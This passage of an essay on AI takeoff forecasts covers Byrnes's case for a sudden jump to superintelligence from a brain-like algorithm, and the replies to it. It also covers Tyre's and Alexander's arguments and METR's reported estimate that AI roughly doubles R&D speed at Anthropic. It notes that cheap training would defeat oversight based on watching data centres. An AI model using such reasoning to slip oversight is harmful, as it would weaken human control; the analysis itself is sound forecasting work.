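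If each token has a 1% chance of error, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from an error, which now looks wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to check its work and try other approaches during training, and reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens before they give a correct answer.

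LeCun's argument about prediction is better. A system that learns from video by predicting every pixel uses much of its capacity on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In LeCun's alternative, one network turns each part of the video into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the list for the missing part. The lists can omit details like the leaves while still including important things like an approaching car. EfficientZero used similar prediction to learn Atari games from two hours of play. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a model this way on more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan simple movements for a robot arm. LeCun's new company has raised $1.03 billion to develop the approach.

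All three want AI to learn more from less experience, but they disagree about how. LeCun's method already has working precursors, so if it turns out to be the missing ingredient, those precursors will have given some warning.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes's 2025 essay gives the most detailed case for a sudden jump. He doubts that language models will ever become general AI, even if companies add more training or software. His test for general AI is whether it can write a business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people can do this, so some algorithm can. Byrnes thinks it is the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which nobody yet understands.

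Byrnes expects this algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could run an AI as capable and fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch, though slowly. He puts the training compute at about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is a thousandth of GPT-4's and less than a tenth of GPT-3's. A reader estimated in the discussion that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000, and at that price Byrnes's training run would cost roughly $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and governments could not control the technology by watching a few large data centres.

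Byrnes expects early versions of brain-like AI to look unimpressive. A language model becomes useful quickly because it imitates what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did from random play. Until it had almost reached human level, language models would do almost everything better, so few people would pay attention to it. He thinks that going from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field, would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the work at millions of person-years.

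Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and the whole change might happen in a single training run of a few weeks. This doesn't require self-improvement, because in Bostrom's formula the right algorithm makes recalcitrance so low that ordinary human effort is enough. Byrnes also expects a second kind of overhang. Neuroscientists have published roughly 100,000 papers on details of the brain, and once researchers understood the main algorithm, they could search these papers for any remaining tricks. He is much less sure when the discovery will come, and says it will probably take 5 to 25 years.

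AlphaGo Zero supports part of this story. It started with random moves and after 36 hours overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so a system that learns from scratch can pass through the human range very quickly. But it had useful precursors, and it could play millions of practice games that perfectly matched the real task. Byrnes thinks existing training environments and access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably be enough for a brain-like AI. That seems optimistic for skills like running a company, where decisions may take years to show results.

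### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on the essay argued that a less efficient version of the new algorithm would come first, would work on a large cluster of chips, and could be combined with language models. This argument is stronger if Byrnes is right about compute. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10^22 operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10^25, which OpenAI could already afford in 2022. Someone should therefore be able to build an expensive form of brain-like AI well before anyone can build it on a gaming chip.

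Byrnes could answer that the early versions will be incomplete rather than inefficient, and that extra computing power can't replace a missing mechanism. He also asks critics to name what would slow progress. If speed, size and copying are all easy to improve, slow progress would require some other bottleneck in a system that already does impressive work, and he can't see what it would be. The challenge is fair, but developers often discover such bottlenecks only by building the system, and Cyc's developers did not expect theirs.

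Another commenter doubted that one gaming chip would be enough. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses corresponds to a one-byte parameter, the model needs 100 terabytes of memory, or about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. The comparison between synapses and parameters is very rough, and Byrnes bases his estimate on the calculations he thinks the brain performs. But many companies could afford 3,000 cards, so much of his forecast would hold even if his hardware estimate were far too low.

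Some readers questioned whether the cortex is the missing ingredient. One thought that it builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack the parts of the brain beneath it, which are involved in motivation and choosing actions. General AI might then require only a few small additions to a language model rather than a new kind of system, and developers could add crude versions of them one at a time.

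Byrnes and a critic also disagreed about how much of human ability comes from imitation. The critic pointed out that a human brain needs many years of teaching, and that no child who grew up without human contact is known to have become a genius. Byrnes replied that deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to copy, invented a new sign language together. This is good evidence that people do more than imitate. However, the children had one another and grew up in a society full of useful objects and customs, so their case does not show that a single brain-like system could achieve much alone.

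Byrnes's low opinion of language models has held up less well. He expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. His example of a well-known problem that can resist every effort to solve it was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but a proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. No AI has passed his test of founding a billion-dollar company. However, his claim that imitating human text naturally limits how capable models can become is harder to defend now that they also learn from checked results.

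### Tyre's two worlds

Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, describes two possible situations. In the first, researchers already have every idea they need, and each model will be a little better than the last until one of them is general AI. This could still happen very fast, even within weeks. In the second, language models lack something they need to do open-ended scientific work, and someone eventually adds it.

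In Tyre's second world, developers would add the missing piece to a system that already surpasses people in breadth of knowledge, speed and the amount of text it can consider at once, rather than start from nothing as in Byrnes's forecast. The first general AI would therefore be superhuman from the start. Even if it were an early, crude version of its approach, as GPT-2 was for language models, it might be the most capable being on Earth. Tyre suggests that the missing piece might be a form of continual learning that lets an AI reorganise its concepts based on experience, and thinks the change could take hours or days.

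The argument has the right structure, because if an AI's abilities multiply together, the last one adds more when the others are stronger. Reasoning training partly tests this, since developers added it to models that already had vast knowledge, and the models kept that knowledge. Yet o1 was only about 1.3 years ahead of the older trend.

Someone replying to Tyre used the same example, noting that OpenAI had a prototype long before o1 and that companies usually test an idea on small models first. The writer gave a roughly 10% chance that an algorithmic breakthrough would lead to very powerful AI within about a month, starting from well below that level. They gave a roughly 40% chance, with a lot of uncertainty, that very powerful AI would emerge while an approach invented within the previous year was making progress substantially faster. These are personal estimates, but the distinction is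 useful because the second scenario also needs an important new idea and still allows months of warning.

Early versions of a continual learner might be less useful than early reasoning models were. One reader in the Astral Codex Ten discussion imagined an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. The reader argued that nobody would put up with a machine that needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task an employee learns from 5 to 10, so such systems will be useful only once they learn efficiently. This is one of the better arguments for the third premise, that partial versions are worth little, but it applies best to a personal assistant with one teacher. A customer service system that handles thousands of similar cases a day could collect 1,000 examples in a morning, so slow learners could still earn money in some jobs while researchers improved them.

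### How soon a new approach could arrive

Some people who think language models will fail conclude that general AI is far away. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size happened a years ago, one version of the rule gives:

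chance of the next one within t years = t / (a + t)

The chance reaches 50% when t equals a, and 25% when t is a third of a. Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and to modern deep learning. The last two rows below extend it to later breakthroughs on his list:

| Last breakthrough of this size | Years ago in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
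| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Long chains of reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The forecast depends heavily on how big an idea is missing, which is the point in dispute. One past interval is also weak evidence for any date. But Alexander only needs to show that a new approach could come within a few years, and the calculation is enough for that.

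He also argues that progress with a new approach is likely to continue from where language models stop, at about the same rate. As long as scaling works, large companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If it stops working, they will try the many proposals they already have until one succeeds. On this view, extrapolating current progress is the best forecast even if language models can't reach general AI themselves.

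This second argument fits poorly with another part of the essay. Alexander points out that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that companies could immediately give a new method enormous computing power. This overhang, from the fourth premise of the missing-insight argument, is a reason to expect the new method to overtake the old trend quickly. The transformer's history suggests a gain equal to a few years of progress, but an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes expects would gain far more.

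### An insight during a research boom

Shulman objects that a secret sauce arriving just as self-improvement gets going would be a "separate, additional miracle", and this objection applies to all these forecasts. Shulman adds that AI has passed human ability in one field after another over decades, using much less computing power than a brain. This suggests a smoother path than the one our ancestors took.

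To estimate the size of the coincidence roughly, suppose the discovery needs between 5 and 25 years of research at the ordinary pace, with every year in that range equally likely. The chance that it falls in a particular two-year period within the range is 2/20, or 10%. If AI doubles the speed of research during those two years, researchers do four years' worth of work, and the chance rises to 20%. A research boom therefore makes the timing less of a coincidence than Shulman suggests. But the boom would also help researchers find and improve the weaker versions, which makes a jump without predecessors less likely.

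The speed-up appears to have begun. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had since risen 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year of work puts the company about 11 months ahead of its old trend.

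METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If progress would have continued at the old rate without these changes and now runs at twice that rate, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0 and other changes supply 0.2. METR thinks those other changes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

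The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to whether AI is any better at inventing a new learning algorithm.

If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the feedback loop argument more than the missing insight argument, because better tools can speed up hundreds of ordinary improvements. But outsiders can't check what those improvements were. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Anthropic could therefore use an important new idea for some time before anyone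 outside the company knew about it, although the idea's effects on released models would be harder to hide.
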